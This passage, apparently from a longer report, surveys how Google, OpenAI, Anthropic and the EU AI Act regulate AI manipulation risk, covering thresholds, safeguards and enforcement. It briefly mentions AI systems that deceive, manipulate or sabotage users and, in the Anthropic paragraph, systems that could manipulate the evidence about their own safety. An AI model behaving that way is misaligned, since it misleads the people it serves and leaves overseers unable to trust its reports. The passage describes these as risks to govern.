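The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a way people could misuse the company's models. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory because the research is at an early stage. It recommends the same level of security against theft of the model as for the cyber and weapons thresholds.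 Google argues against more costly protection on the grounds that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

Google can still sell a model that reaches the threshold. It may add safeguards such as further training, monitoring and checks on users' identity, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In deciding, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. So if one company releases a manipulative model carelessly, others may have less reason to hold theirs back.

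Google DeepMind (2026) also measures how well a model's manipulation works (efficacy) separately from how readily the model tries to manipulate (propensity). This matches the distinction between ability and disposition.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the risk to the company's Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. To receive priority under the framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion seems most likely to fail the last test, since campaigns usually work slowly and people can respond to them.

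Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a category for research. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, a researcher at the think tank RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model.

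Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) treats manipulation mainly as a disposition. For AI systems that could sabotage important work, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that sabotage won't lead to a catastrophe, and suggests including evidence that the systems "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Anthropic also warns that once AI systems can automate research, they may produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so evaluators should consider that the systems might have manipulated it. Anthropic leaves concerns outside catastrophic risk to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

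The European Union requires the makers of the most advanced models to deal with manipulation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Bengio helped draft, gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must then reduce any unacceptable risk and reassess until every risk is acceptable.

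Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that companies with the most advanced models must take measures against harmful manipulation and chatbots must tell users they are AI. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

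The act also bans manipulative uses of AI that materially distort people's behavior and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, but only if a case meets several demanding conditions, some of them highly subjective. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the act's explanatory text, includes harms that accumulate over time, whereas Google treats slowness as a reason for less costly security.

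These rules mainly address AI systems that manipulate people, or that someone uses to manipulate people directly. They don't clearly cover the minister who reads an accurate forecast and then picks the fourth offer. Her system deceives nobody and never contacts the rival, so her own parliament would probably be responsible for stopping her.
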